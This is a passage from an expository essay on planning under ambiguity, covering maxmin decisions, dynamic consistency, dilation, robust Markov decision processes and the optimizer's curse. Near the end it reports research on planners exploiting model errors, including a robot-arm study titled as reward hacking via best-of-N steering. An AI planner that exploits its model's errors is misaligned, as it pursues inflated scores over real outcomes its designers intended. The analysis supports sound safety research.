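The last line is an instance of the sure-thing principle, and Ellsberg's choices (f1 and f4) violate it. The naive and sophisticated agents give up dynamic consistency, and the resolute agent gives up consequentialism. Another option is to require an agent's set of probabilities to be rectangular when the agent expects a certain kind of news.

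The argument also assumes reduction, which treats a plan with several steps as equivalent to a single bet with the same outcomes. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, defend Ellsberg's choices by rejecting this assumption. They think it can be reasonable to value knowing one's chances. At the start, the red plan has a known chance of 2/3 and the black plan has a chance somewhere between 1/3 and 1. After "not yellow", the chance of red could be anything from 0 to 2/3, so the reason for choosing the red plan no longer holds. An agent that foresees this should plan to bet on black from the start, even though it would choose f4 if it expected no news. In their view, sticking with red would mean ignoring what the agent knows about its chances.

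An agent that follows this advice never abandons a plan. But it accepts a plan that the maxmin rule values at 10/3, when it could have had one valued at 20/3 by choosing before the announcement. It therefore still has a reason to avoid the news.

### Information and commitment

Siniscalchi denies that the agent chooses before the announcement because it dislikes information. Choosing early leaves it with less information but also lets it act on its current preferences, so the choice doesn't show which of these it cares about. Similarly, someone who prefers an even chance of 10 or nothing to a sure 2 need not enjoy risk, because the gamble also pays more on average.

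We can measure the value of information alone by letting the agent commit in advance to any plan, including plans that depend on the news. Information then can never make the agent worse off, because it could always commit to ignoring the news. In the example above, the announcement is worth nothing to such an agent, because the same two bets are available with or without it.

Siniscalchi therefore changes the example to make the news useful. The agent now chooses between a ticket that pays 10 on black or yellow and one that pays 10 only on red.

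| Situation | Plan the agent follows | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No news | The black-or-yellow ticket | 10/3 |
| News, and the agent can bind itself | The red ticket after "not yellow", the other ticket after "yellow" | 20/3 |
| News, but the agent can't bind itself | The black-or-yellow ticket in both cases | 10/3 |

The news is worth an extra 10/3 if the agent can commit to using it as looks best at the start. If the agent can't commit, it loses the whole gain. Siniscalchi has another example, with four states, in which the agent loses only part of the gain. So an agent that refuses information is weighing the value of the information against the value of commitment, and either can be larger.

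Refusing information is a sensible response to what the agent expects itself to do later, but this doesn't show that the later choices are sensible. Critics object that the agent needs protection only from its own rule. Siniscalchi answers that he can't see an objective difference between a smoker's craving and a preference for black after hearing "not yellow", since both come from processes in the brain. That answer may be good enough for people, but it is a poor one for a program, because its designers can rewrite the rule that produces the later choice.

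### What news the agent expects

Hill questions how the critics set up the problem. Dynamic consistency compares an agent's plans with its preferences in the situations it is planning for, so it matters which situations the agent has in mind. Most arguments assume that the agent expects to learn whether the ball is yellow and nothing else. But an agent that isn't sure what it will be told might also allow for being told nothing.

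A maxmin agent prefers to bet on red or yellow if it hears nothing, but prefers to bet on black if it hears "not yellow". Because its preferences differ between the situations it expects, consistency doesn't settle which plan it should prefer at the start. Hill requires only that if one act is at least as good as another in every situation the agent expects, it is also at least as good at the start. He proves that a maxmin agent can satisfy both this condition and consequentialism and still make Ellsberg's choices.

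The critics can reply that the agent may know exactly what kind of announcement is coming. Hill proves that a consistent agent in this position must have a set of probabilities that doesn't lead to Ellsberg's choices. He concludes that an agent with Ellsberg's preferences isn't expecting only that announcement. If it then accepts an offer of exactly this news, its beliefs change when it accepts, before it hears the news.

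The following example illustrates a different account of why an agent might refuse information. Suppose an investor can bet on how well a new drug will perform. The drug has a 1/3 chance of performing regularly, but the separate chances of it performing well and badly are unknown. A bet on regular performance pays 10 if it wins, so it is worth 10/3. The investor expects to learn later whether the performance is regular, but the company offers to tell the investor instead whether it is bad.

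In Hill's example, an investor who accepts the new report puts the chance of a bad performance between 1/5 and 3/5, and the chance of a regular one, if it isn't bad, between 1/3 and 1. The bet is then worth at least 10 × 2/5 × 1/3, or 4/3. The investor refuses because the new report would replace a more useful one. If the company offered it as an addition, the investor would still know the chance of 1/3 and would never have a reason to refuse. In general, a consistent agent never has a reason to refuse an offer if the set of probabilities it would hold after accepting lies inside the set it would hold after refusing.

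This is convincing for an investor who is unsure what a company will disclose, but less so for the urn. The agent knows that 40 of the 120 balls are black, and agreeing to hear about yellow doesn't change that number. Yet if the agent expects exactly this announcement, Hill's condition requires it either to let the probability of black vary around 1/3 or to stop being uncertain about the share of red balls. A robot's situation is often more like the urn agent's than the investor's, because its designers know what its sensors measure and when they will report.

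### When every observation widens the range

In the three-colour urn, one of the two possible announcements settles whether the ball is black, since a yellow ball can't be. In other cases, every possible observation widens the agent's range of probabilities. Statisticians call this dilation. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) describe it as a uniform loss of precision in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*. They had worked out a year earlier which sets of probabilities are prone to it.

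Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, give an example with a coin. Urns X and Y hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. If X holds x black marbles, the probability of drawing black is

½ × x/10 + ½ × (10 − x)/10 = ½

whatever x is. But if the agent learns that the coin selected X, the probability of black becomes x/10, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If it learns that the coin selected Y, the probability becomes (10 − x)/10, which has the same range. The agent knows in advance that it will lose its precise probability whichever urn it hears about. Raiffa's coin toss removed ambiguity by averaging over two ambiguous bets, and here the agent loses the same benefit by finding out how the coin landed.

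Now suppose the agent can take a bet that wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. Before the agent knows which urn was selected, the bet has an expected value of exactly 1, so the agent accepts. Once it knows the urn, the expected value could be as low as −1, so it declines and gets 0. A maxmin agent that foresees this will pay any amount below 1 to avoid learning the result of the toss.

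This conflicts with a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Good showed that an agent with a single distribution never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before it decides. Let U(A|E) be the expected utility of act A after evidence E. The agent can expect

max over A of [sum over E of P(E) × U(A|E)]

if it decides without looking, and

sum over E of [P(E) × max over A of U(A|E)]

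if it looks first. The second value can't be lower, because an average of maximums is never below the maximum of the averages. For example, if the agent knew that X held all the black marbles, it would bet after hearing "X" and decline after hearing "Y". It could then expect ½ × 3 + ½ × 0, or 1.5, instead of 1. Free evidence here means evidence that costs nothing and doesn't affect the outcomes themselves, unlike being told how a novel ends.

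The proof fails for maxmin because the agent judges its later choices by different distributions. After hearing "X" it prepares for urn X to have no black marbles, and after hearing "Y" it prepares for urn Y to have none. The urns can't both lack black marbles, since there are ten in total. If the agent bet in both cases, its expected winnings would be 1 however the marbles were divided. By declining in both cases it gets nothing, much as Elga's agent did when it turned down two bets that together guaranteed a profit.

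Bradley and Steele describe a conflict between three plausible claims: it is irrational to pay to avoid free evidence, it is not irrational to have imprecise beliefs, and every plausible decision rule for imprecise beliefs sometimes allows such a payment. They resolve it by distinguishing rules that permit the payment from rules that require it. They favour a rule, like Peter Walley's, that excludes an option only if another is better under every distribution. After the agent learns which urn was selected, this rule permits both betting and declining, so the agent may choose to learn. Bradley and Steele prove that the rule never requires the agent to pay to stay ignorant. They count it against maxmin that it does require this.

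This helps only while the agent can leave the choice open. A program has to act once it knows the urn, and if it uses maxmin to choose among the permitted options, it will decline the bet after either result. If it foresees this, it will again be willing to pay not to learn.

Bradley and Stefánsson are more willing to defend paying to avoid the information. Using almost the same pair of urns, they point out that the result of the toss doesn't help the agent choose a colour and takes away its known even chance. They argue that if it is reasonable to care about known chances, it is reasonable to avoid news that removes them, and a critic can't use that behaviour as evidence that the attitude is irrational. But a sensible person can ignore useless evidence, as Bradley and Steele note. Ignoring it seems better than paying to avoid it, but an agent that updates every distribution and then applies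 maxmin can't ignore it.

Dilation need not last. If the agent could keep drawing a marble from urn X and replacing it, it would gradually learn how many black marbles the urn holds. Stewart and Nielsen, in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, contrast dilation, a short-run effect, with the long-run results that Bayesians often cite, in which different priors matter less as evidence accumulates. An agent that has to act right after the first observation can't wait for more evidence.

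### Programs that replan at every step

An AI planner behaves like the naive agent if it uses maxmin, updates its set of models as it goes, and replans after every step. It chooses its first action as though it would follow the rest of the plan, and then reconsiders.

Suppose a warehouse robot is looking for a crate worth 10 and has time to check two of three shelves. Its records give a probability of 1/3 that the crate is on shelf 1. Otherwise the crate is on shelf 2 or shelf 3, with unknown odds. A short route covers shelves 1 and 3. A longer route uses battery worth 1, starts at shelf 3, and lets the robot choose between shelves 1 and 2 afterwards. The planner chooses the long route with shelf 2 as the second stop, which has a known 2/3 chance of finding the crate and is worth 17/3. The short route is worth only 10/3 in the worst case. If shelf 3 is empty, the robot plans again. Shelf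 2 may have had no chance of holding the crate, so the robot goes to shelf 1. It has then checked the same two shelves as on the short route and used more battery.

Designers could make the planner predict its own later choices. It would then take the short route in this example. In other cases, it might decide not to use a sensor, or accept a loss to commit to a route before a report arrives. Few designers would want a robot that avoids information because of how it will react to it.

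They could also make it stick to its original plan. Al-Najjar and Weinstein emphasise that an agent with a single distribution makes the same choices whether it works out the best response to each observation as it arrives or works out a complete plan in advance. Such an agent never has to consider situations it doesn't reach. A maxmin planner that follows its initial plan can't rely on this shortcut. With two possible observations at each of 20 steps, it has to plan for more than a million sequences of observations, while a planner that responds as it goes needs only 20 searches. A plan made in advance also has no instructions for an observation that none of the planner's models predicted, and such observations are one of the main reasons for replanning.

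A change of course after new information is often part of the original plan. Suppose the robot at the wet floor can test its tyres first, and the probability p that they grip lies between 0.2 and 0.6. The tyres hold in the test with probability 0.9 if M1 is right and 0.3 if M2 is right. The best plan at the start is to cross slowly (Mixed) if they hold and take the detour (Safe) if they slip. Its lowest expected utility is 43, compared with 40 for taking the detour without a test, so the test is worthwhile for this robot. After either result, the robot still prefers the action it planned.

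The plan does not reverse here because p = 0.2 is the worst case for every sensible plan, both before and after the test, so the robot acts like an agent with that single prior. The shelf search goes wrong because shelves 2 and 3 offset each other until the robot looks at one of them.

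## Ways to make worst-case plans consistent over time

A maxmin agent that updates every distribution in its set may abandon its own plan when news arrives. Economists and engineers have devised several procedures to prevent this, all with drawbacks. A convenient test for these procedures is the three-colour urn, which holds 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow. When yellow pays 10, the plan to bet on red after hearing "not yellow" is worth 20/3 at the start, and the plan to bet on black is worth 10/3. After hearing "not yellow", however, the agent prefers to bet on black.

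### Predicting one's own later choices

In the 1950s the economist Robert Strotz proposed a procedure, now called consistent planning, for people whose preferences change over time. An agent with a set of probabilities can also use it by working backwards from its last decision.

1. For every situation in which it might make its last choice, the agent updates its set and works out which option it will prefer there.
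2. It moves back to the previous choice, discards every plan that depends on a later choice it will not make, and picks the best of the remaining plans.
3. It repeats step 2 until it reaches the present.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein's sophisticated agent plans this way. In the urn problem it settles for the black plan, so it never has to change its mind. But it loses half the value it could have guaranteed at the start, and it has a reason to avoid the announcement.

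Consistent planning is also slow. An agent with a single distribution can replace each later situation with one number, the value of reaching it. A maxmin agent can't do this in step 2, because a distribution that is bad for one branch of a plan may be good for another. It has to evaluate every surviving plan as a whole against the original set of distributions.

### Rectangular sets

In 2003 Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed restricting the set of distributions so that one number per situation is enough. For the urn, let m be the probability of hearing "not yellow" and c the probability that the ball is black if it is not yellow. Then

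P(black) = m × c, P(red) = m × (1 − c), P(yellow) = 1 − m.

A set is rectangular for this announcement if combining any admissible m with any admissible c gives a member of the set. In longer problems, the same must hold at every step for any admissible distribution over the next observation and any admissible conditional distributions after it.

The agent can then look for the worst case one step at a time. Let h be the history so far, and let M(h, a) be the set of admissible distributions over the next observation o if the agent takes action a. The value of reaching h is

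V(h) = max over a of min over m in M(h, a) of Σ m(o) × V(h, a, o),

and at the end V is simply the utility of the outcome. An agent that follows this recursion has no reason to reverse a plan, because the worst case it prepares for at the start combines the worst cases it will prepare for later.

The urn's original set is not rectangular. If the urn holds r red balls, then m = (40 + r)/120 and c = 40/(40 + r), so their product, P(black), is always 1/3. Both m and c can range from 1/3 to 1. To make the set rectangular, the agent has to admit every pair of these values, and P(black) then ranges from 1/9 to 1. The lower end combines the m of an urn with no red balls and the c of an urn with 80 red balls. The agent has therefore discarded the one thing it knew for certain, that 40 of the 120 balls are black.

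| Bet | Pays 10 on | Lowest value, original set | Lowest value, rectangular set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| f1 | black | 10/3 | 10/9 |
| f2 | red | 0 | 0 |
| f3 | black or yellow | 10/3 | 10/3 |
| f4 | red or yellow | 20/3 | 0 |

The agent now prefers f3 to f4, although f4 wins with exactly 80 of the 120 balls. It plans to bet on black after "not yellow" and later does so. With the same change, the robot that searched three shelves for a crate would take the short route from the start and save its battery, but it would also stop relying on its records about shelf 1.

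A smaller rectangular set doesn't solve the problem. If m × c must equal 1/3 for every admissible pair, only one m and one c are possible, so the set contains a single distribution and no ambiguity remains. Hill's consistency condition leaves the agent with the same two options.

Whether a set is rectangular also depends on the news the agent expects. If someone will announce whether the ball is black, the original set is rectangular, because the 1/3 chance of black can be combined with any split between red and yellow. Designers therefore need to know what a planner will observe, and in what order, before they can specify its set. Adding a sensor can change the set even though nobody has learned anything about the world. An agent that expects no announcement can keep the original set and value f4 at 20/3. If agreeing to hear whether the ball is yellow would make it enlarge the set and lower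 that value, it has a reason to refuse. The aversion to information then returns when the agent decides whether to hear the announcement.

### Robust Markov decision processes

Engineers mostly use rectangular sets in robust Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process is a planning problem in which the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. (A state here is a situation the agent can be in, such as a position in a warehouse.) P(s, a, s′) is the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, and r(s, a, s′) is the reward for that move. A reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor γ is below 1. In the robust version, the designers know only that the transition probabilities lie in a set K. The planner looks for the policy π with the highest worst-case return,

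max over π of min over P in K of R(π, P),

where R is the expected discounted sum of rewards.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of rectangular set. A set that is rectangular by state allows any combination of admissible transition probabilities out of different states. A set that is rectangular by state and action also allows any combination across the actions available in the same state.

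Let K_s be the set of admissible transition probabilities out of state s. For sets that are rectangular by state, the robust Bellman equation is

v(s) = max over π(s) of min over P in K_s of Σ_a π(s, a) Σ_s′ P(s, a, s′) × [r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′)],

where π(s, a) is the probability of choosing action a in state s. If K is also closed and convex, the solution v gives the best worst-case return from every state. A single policy that looks only at the current state achieves it. The planner can start from any guess for v and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so 22 rounds with γ = 0.9 cut it to less than a tenth.

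If the set is rectangular by state and action, the equation simplifies to

v(s) = max over a of min over P in K_sa of Σ_s′ P(s, a, s′) × [r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′)],

where K_sa covers one action only. Wang and Atia (2026), in *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, describe this case as a game against an opponent who sees the agent's action and then picks the transition probabilities. An opponent limited to sets that are rectangular by state has to pick them before seeing the action, so the agent may gain by choosing at random. Against the stronger opponent, random choice doesn't help.

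### One fixed unknown or a new one at every step

One of Grand-Clément's examples shows how much the choice of set can matter. It can be told as a story about two doors. An agent at a junction opens the left or the right door. The left door leads to a good room with probability p and the right door with probability 1 − p. Otherwise the agent ends up in a bad room. It earns 1 in the good room and nothing in the bad one, and then returns to the junction. With γ = 0.9, an agent that always found the good room would earn

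0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + … ≈ 4.74.

Suppose one of two models, p = 1 or p = 0, is true throughout. The agent can open a door at random on the first visit, see where it leads, and go to the good room on every later visit. This earns 0.9 × ½ + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …, or about 4.29, under either model. The best policy that ignores the past is to toss a coin on every visit, which earns 2.37.

| What may be true | Highest guaranteed return | A plan that achieves it |
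| --- | --- | --- |
| One door is always good and the other always bad | 4.29 | Try a door at random, then use what it revealed |
| The left door is good with a fixed probability p, anywhere from 0 to 1 | 2.37 | Toss a coin on every visit |
| The good door may change between visits | 2.37 | Toss a coin on every visit |
| Each door may lead to the bad room, whatever the other does | 0 | Any plan |

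The robust Bellman equation gives 2.37 even for the set in the first row. That set is rectangular by state, because only the junction has unknown transition probabilities, but it is not convex. Making it convex allows every value of p, including 1/2. If p is 1/2, both doors are equally good and there is nothing to learn, so every plan earns 2.37.

This is consistent with the earlier result that adding mixtures of models to a credal set makes no difference to maxmin, because that result concerns a different kind of mixture. An agent that gives each model a probability of one half can still find out which one is true, whereas in a model with p = 1/2 the good room is redrawn at random on every visit.

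When p is fixed but could be anything, the plan that tries one door and then uses what it revealed also guarantees 2.37, so maxmin ranks it equal to the coin. Yet it does better than the coin for every p except 1/2, and earns about 3.60 when p is 0.9. A planner that solves the Bellman equation misses this plan because it finds only policies that ignore the past. Breaking ties in favour of plans that are never worse and sometimes better would recover the benefit of learning here.

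If the good door can change between visits, the learning plan guarantees only 0.45, because the first visit may reveal nothing about the later ones. Grand-Clément proves that if an opponent can choose new transition probabilities at every step after seeing the state, only the rectangular version of the set matters. Making a set rectangular therefore doesn't lower the guarantee when conditions vary independently from one visit to the next, as puddles on a warehouse floor might, but it can lower it a lot when the unknown is a fixed fact, such as whether the robot's tyres grip on wet concrete.

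The last row of the table uses a set that is rectangular by state and action. This set includes the case where both doors lead to the bad room, which neither original model allows. Every plan is then worth 0, so the planner has no basis for choosing.

Enlarging a set of models lowers the return it guarantees, but the guarantee still holds. If the original set has a 95% chance of containing the true transition probabilities, the larger set has at least that chance, so the planner's policy will earn at least its worst-case return over the larger set with at least 95% probability. However, the policy may do worse under the models the designers believed in.

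The coin-tossing policies also have the weakness of Raiffa's coin. Suppose the good door can change, and the coin has just selected the left door. The worst case is now that the left door is bad, which lowers the value from 2.37 to 1.92. An agent that reconsiders would rather toss again. Rectangularity by state keeps the plan consistent as new states arrive, but not after the agent sees the result of its own coin toss.

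### Why the assumption is hard to relax

The urn's reversal also appears in robust Markov decision processes when two states share an unknown parameter. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent is equally likely to start in either of two states, and the shared parameter p can be anything from 0 to 1. In the first state, the better action earns 1 − p. In the second, the agent can take a guaranteed 0 or a gamble worth 2p − 1.

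If the agent plans before it knows where it will start, its best plan is to toss a coin between the sure 0 and the gamble in the second state. The expected return is then

½ × (1 − p) + ½ × ½ × (2p − 1) = ¼

for every p. A high p is bad in the first state and good for the gamble, so the gamble works as a hedge. But an agent that finds itself in the second state has no further use for the hedge. The gamble could be worth −1, so it takes the sure 0. Before it knew the starting state, a plan to do that would have guaranteed nothing.

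Rectangularity rules out hedges of this kind by letting p take a different value in each state. Grand-Clément proves that, for closed and convex sets, the robust Bellman equation gives the right answer for every choice of rewards, starting point and discount factor only if the set is rectangular by state. With at least two states and two actions, the same condition is necessary to guarantee that one policy is best from every starting point, even if the policy can use the whole history. If that policy must also avoid random choices, a closed and convex set has to be rectangular by state and action.

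These results cover all possible rewards, so there may be exceptions for particular kinds of reward. In one family of sets, every transition probability is a known mixture of a few unknown factors that vary independently. Such sets are usually not rectangular, but they keep some of the useful properties if the reward for an action doesn't depend on which state it leads to.

Without rectangularity or some special structure, even computing a fixed policy's worst-case return can be very hard. Grand-Clément shows that deciding whether this return falls below a given number can be NP-hard, meaning that no fast method is known and most computer scientists doubt one exists. The proof uses the problem of deciding whether a network of points joined by one-way links has a route that visits every point once before returning to the start. The policy earns 1 whenever it is at the starting point, so the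 worst transition probabilities keep it away for as long as possible. Its worst-case return reaches a certain minimum exactly when such a route exists, so a fast way to compute that return would also solve the route problem quickly.

Scoring a fixed policy is easy when there are only a few models, but finding the best plan can be NP-hard even with two. The best plan in the two-door example was obvious because one visit resolves all the uncertainty. In general, the planner has to decide how much to give up now for information it can use later.

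### When deciding after the data adds new beliefs

An agent that updates its set of distributions and then decides separately after each observation behaves as if it had planned in advance with the enlarged, rectangular set. Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, asks when this leaves the agent's original beliefs intact, for problems in which all the distributions in the set agree on the probability of each observation.

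In Lim's example, a decision maker considers a policy that a study has tested in another population. The policy's effect in the study population is either −2 or 2, with equal probability, and its effect in the target population is within 1 of that. The decision maker also believes that the expected effect in the target population is exactly 0. There is, say, a 90% chance that the data will point to the correct effect in the study population.

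Before the data arrive, a plan to approve the policy whatever they show has an expected effect of 0, which is no worse than rejecting it. After the data arrive, the lowest expected effect of approval is −2.4 if the data are bad and 0.8 if they are good, for an average of −0.8. With perfect data the average would be −1, so better evidence makes the same decision look worse.

The two worst cases contradict each other. The decision maker assumes that the possible effects in the target population are −3 and 3 after bad data, but −1 and 1 after good data. Combining these assumptions produces beliefs under which the expected effect is no longer 0, and the original set contained no such beliefs.

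Lim proves that deciding after seeing the data adds no new beliefs exactly when the set of beliefs has a form called partially identified ambiguity. In this form, the possible facts fall into groups, and the data can help distinguish between groups but not between facts in the same group. Each group has a fixed probability, and the agent can combine any admissible distribution within one group with any admissible distribution within another. The belief that the expected effect is 0 breaks this condition because the distribution within one group then limits which distributions are admissible in the others.

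Bradley and Steele's two urns of marbles also violate this condition, because the more black marbles there are in urn X, the fewer there are in urn Y. The theorem does not cover the three-colour urn, because the chance of hearing "not yellow" differs between its distributions.

Lim concludes that people should decide after seeing the data only under partially identified ambiguity. Lim's benchmark is planning in advance, because it preserves the original set of priors. This benchmark is a useful test for designers who have specified a set and want the planner to respect it. It will not persuade someone who thinks that only the possibilities that remain after the data should matter, because it gives priority to the agent's initial beliefs.

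### Keeping to the original plan

An agent can also choose the best plan for its original set and follow it regardless of what it later prefers. In the urn problem, it bets on red and keeps the full 20/3. This works even if the set isn't rectangular, and many realistic sets aren't. Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, give two reasons. A statistical confidence region usually limits all the errors in a model jointly, so a large error in one place leaves less room for errors elsewhere. A common cause, such as a patient's genetic background, can also affect many transition probabilities at once.

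Wang and Si study plans that run forever, score them by their average reward per step, and assume that one fixed but unknown model is true throughout. They prove that a policy is optimal in the worst case if it learns well enough, meaning that its average shortfall from the best possible policy shrinks to zero at a guaranteed rate under every model in the set. Such policies exist if the models satisfy a condition that, roughly, prevents early mistakes from being permanent. They also construct a case that violates this condition, in which every policy keeps falling short at a steady rate.

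A long-run average is not affected by any loss that eventually stops, so a policy that is optimal by this measure can do arbitrarily badly at first. Wang and Si reduce this problem with a policy that works in stages. In each stage, the agent follows the best policy for a worst-case model while testing that model against what it observes. If the test rejects the model, the agent switches to a standard learning method for the rest of the stage. Its expected total reward then never falls more than a fixed amount below what it would have earned at the worst-case average.

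An agent that follows an old plan can seem to ignore its present beliefs. Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff showed in 2007 that the agent can instead adjust its beliefs to fit the plan. The agent applies Bayes' rule to only some of the distributions in its set, leaving out enough of them that the original plan remains the best one.

In the urn problem, the agent planned to bet on red. Suppose that after learning that the ball is not yellow, it considers only urns with at least 20 red balls. The chance of red is then at least 20/60 and the chance of black at least 40/120, so both bets are worth 10/3 and the agent has no reason to switch. These urns form the largest range that preserves the plan. If the agent could also toss a coin to choose between the two colours, it would have an even chance of winning whatever the urn holds. To preserve the plan, it would then have to exclude every urn with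 fewer than 40 red balls.

If yellow had paid nothing, the agent would have planned to bet on black and could have kept every urn. So after the same announcement about the same ball, it rules out urns with few red balls in one version of the problem but not in the other, even though the announcement is not evidence against those urns. The updated set is better understood as a record of the agent's plan than of the evidence, which is close to Siniscalchi's doubt about agents of this kind.

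### Carrying forward the value of lost branches

AI alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed an update rule that keeps the whole set. It belongs to infra-Bayesianism, a theory of agents whose world is too complex for any of their models to describe fully. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rule for problems with finitely many outcomes.

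The agent pairs each probability distribution μ with a scale λ and an offset b, which starts at 0. Under this pair, a plan with utility f is worth

λ × E_μ[f] + b,

and the agent chooses the plan whose lowest value over all the pairs is highest. When it observes an event L, it removes the states outside L from μ without rescaling the rest. It then adds the value of the removed states to the offset:

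new b = b + λ × Σ μ(s) × g(s), summed over the states s outside L,

where g(s) is what the agent's plan would have earned in state s. Finally, the agent shifts and rescales all the values so that a sure 0 is worth 0 and a sure 1 is worth 1. This last step doesn't affect how it ranks plans.

For an urn with r red balls, λ is 1 and the yellow balls contribute 10 × (80 − r)/120 to the value of any plan. After "not yellow", that amount becomes the offset. The two bets are then worth

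red: 10 × r/120 + 10 × (80 − r)/120 = 20/3,

black: 10 × 40/120 + 10 × (80 − r)/120, which is lowest at r = 80, where it equals 10/3.

These values are the same as at the start, so the agent bets on red as planned. An urn with no red balls is the worst case for the red bet, but it also has the largest offset because it would have been the most likely to produce a yellow ball. The final rescaling changes nothing in this example.

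With a single distribution, the offset adds the same amount to every plan and does not affect the choice, so the rule gives the same results as Bayes' rule. With a set, the offset varies across distributions and can change which one is the worst case. The calculation is manageable if the set is the convex hull of a few distributions, because the agent only needs to update those few.

An agent who follows this rule keeps to the plan by giving up consequentialism. If yellow had paid nothing, the offset would be 0 for every urn. Before rescaling, the red bet would be worth 0 and the black bet 10/3, so the agent would bet on black. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's complaint about sunk costs therefore applies to this agent as much as to any other resolute agent.

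Designers may find the complaint less troubling than a person would. They choose the program before the ball is drawn, when the program that bets on red has the better guarantee. But this defence holds only if they leave the program alone. If they also learn that the ball is not yellow, and judge the bets by updating every distribution, they will want to rewrite the program.

The offset has another drawback, which doesn't show up in the urn example because yellow pays the same whatever the agent does. In general, g depends on how the agent would have acted in the branches it has ruled out. In Bradley and Steele's example, a coin selects urn X or urn Y, and the agent can bet on a black marble to win 3 or lose 1. Suppose the agent planned to bet in either case and hears "X". Counting what it would have won or lost with urn Y, betting is worth exactly 1, while declining could be worth as little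 as −½, so it bets. It also has no reason to pay to avoid hearing the result of the toss. But if it had planned to decline after "Y", the offset would be 0 and betting could be worth as little as −½, so it would decline after "X" as well. Because the update supports whichever plan the agent began with, the agent benefits only if it finds the better plan at the start, including what it would do in situations it may never reach.

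## Why caution may be prudent when a planner exploits model error

Worst-case planning can be made consistent over time, but only by using more computation, discarding knowledge or letting choices depend on what can no longer happen. Designers might accept these drawbacks if worst-case planning protected them from a problem that other methods handle badly. The main candidate is a search's tendency to pick plans that its world model overrates.

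1. Every world model has errors.
2. Search favours plans whose value the model overestimates.
3. Stronger search makes this worse.
4. If the truth lies in the credal set, a plan's worst-case value is a floor on its true expected value, however hard the planner searches.
5. So it is prudent to judge plans by their worst case.

None of these steps mentions a taste for known odds, so the argument could persuade a designer who feels no ambiguity aversion at all.

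### The optimizer's curse

Few people would dispute the first premise. As the AI researcher Abram Demski points out in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, an agent is a small part of the world it has to model, so its model must leave things out. But errors mislead a planner only if they differ between plans, since a model that overrates every plan by 5 points still ranks them correctly.

The second premise rests on a result that James Smith and Robert Winkler named the optimizer's curse in 2006. Suppose a model's estimates are right on average, so that it is as likely to underrate a plan as to overrate it by the same amount. The plan with the highest estimate still tends to be worth less than it appears. Let μ_j be the true value of plan j, V_j its estimate, and i* the plan with the highest estimate. Then

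E[V_i*] ≥ max over j of μ_j ≥ E[μ_i*].

The first inequality holds because the highest estimate is never below the estimate for the truly best plan, and that estimate is right on average. The second holds because no plan is better than the best one. The proof requires no assumption about the shape of the error distribution or whether the errors are independent.

Suppose a planner scores 1,000 plans that are all truly worth 0, with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1. The chance that every error is below t is Φ(t)¹⁰⁰⁰, where Φ(t) is the chance that a single error is below t. This equals one half when t is about 3.2, so the plan with the highest score is typically overestimated by about 3.2. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives average overestimates of about 0.85 for three plans and 2 for thirty. With independent errors, the overestimate would be about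 3.8 for 9,000 plans, the number that a planner using the cross-entropy method might score.

Real differences between plans reduce the optimizer's curse, but not as fast as Smith and Winkler first reported. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports that when the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, the best option is chosen 73% of the time and the average overestimate is 0.54, rather than the 0.22 printed in the original paper.

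Choosing the plan with the highest estimated value also favours plans whose values the model estimates least accurately. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an article in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives an example with five actions worth $10 each and five worth −$20 each. The agent's estimates have a standard deviation of $2 for the good actions and $100 for the bad ones. If it takes the action with the highest estimate, it picks a bad one about 90% of the time.

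Planners can also exploit model error in robot control. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, studied a simulated robot arm whose controller proposes several short movements at each step. A second simulator, to which they had added errors, scored the proposals and picked one. In a task with a frying pan, raising the number of proposals from 5 to 75 increased the predicted reward of the chosen movements from 0.119 to 0.196. An accurate simulator scored the same movements at 0.004 and −0.001, respectively.

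Ordinary checks on a model do not rule out a planner exploiting its errors. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) finds that a policy can show false gains even when the model behind it is accurate, stable and well calibrated. Training a separate evaluation model on held-out data is not enough to prevent this, even if the data come from a randomised trial. The problem is not confined to neural networks and may be worse for simple models such as linear regression.

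### When more search makes the plan worse

The third premise can mean that the winner's overestimate grows with the number of candidates, or that the winner itself gets worse. The first is usually true, but it does not imply the second. The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is over-optimism about the chosen option, which may still be the right choice.

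In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulates a charity evaluator comparing 30 projects. The true effects have a standard deviation of 100 lives, and the estimation errors have a standard deviation of 50. On average, the top-ranked project saves about 183 lives but appears to save 228, an overestimate of about 25%. With 1,000 projects, the top-ranked project saves 290 lives and appears to save 362. The overestimate grows from 45 lives to 72, but the evaluator also finds a much better project.

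The result is different if errors are rare but much larger than the real differences between plans. Suppose the true values of ordinary plans have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, and the model estimates them perfectly. But one plan in a thousand triggers a fault that makes the model estimate its value at 100 when its true value is −50.

| Plans searched | Chance of finding a faulty plan | Winner's average predicted value | Winner's average true value |
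| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1% | 16 | 15 |
| 100 | 10% | 32 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 75 | −20 |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 100 | −50 |

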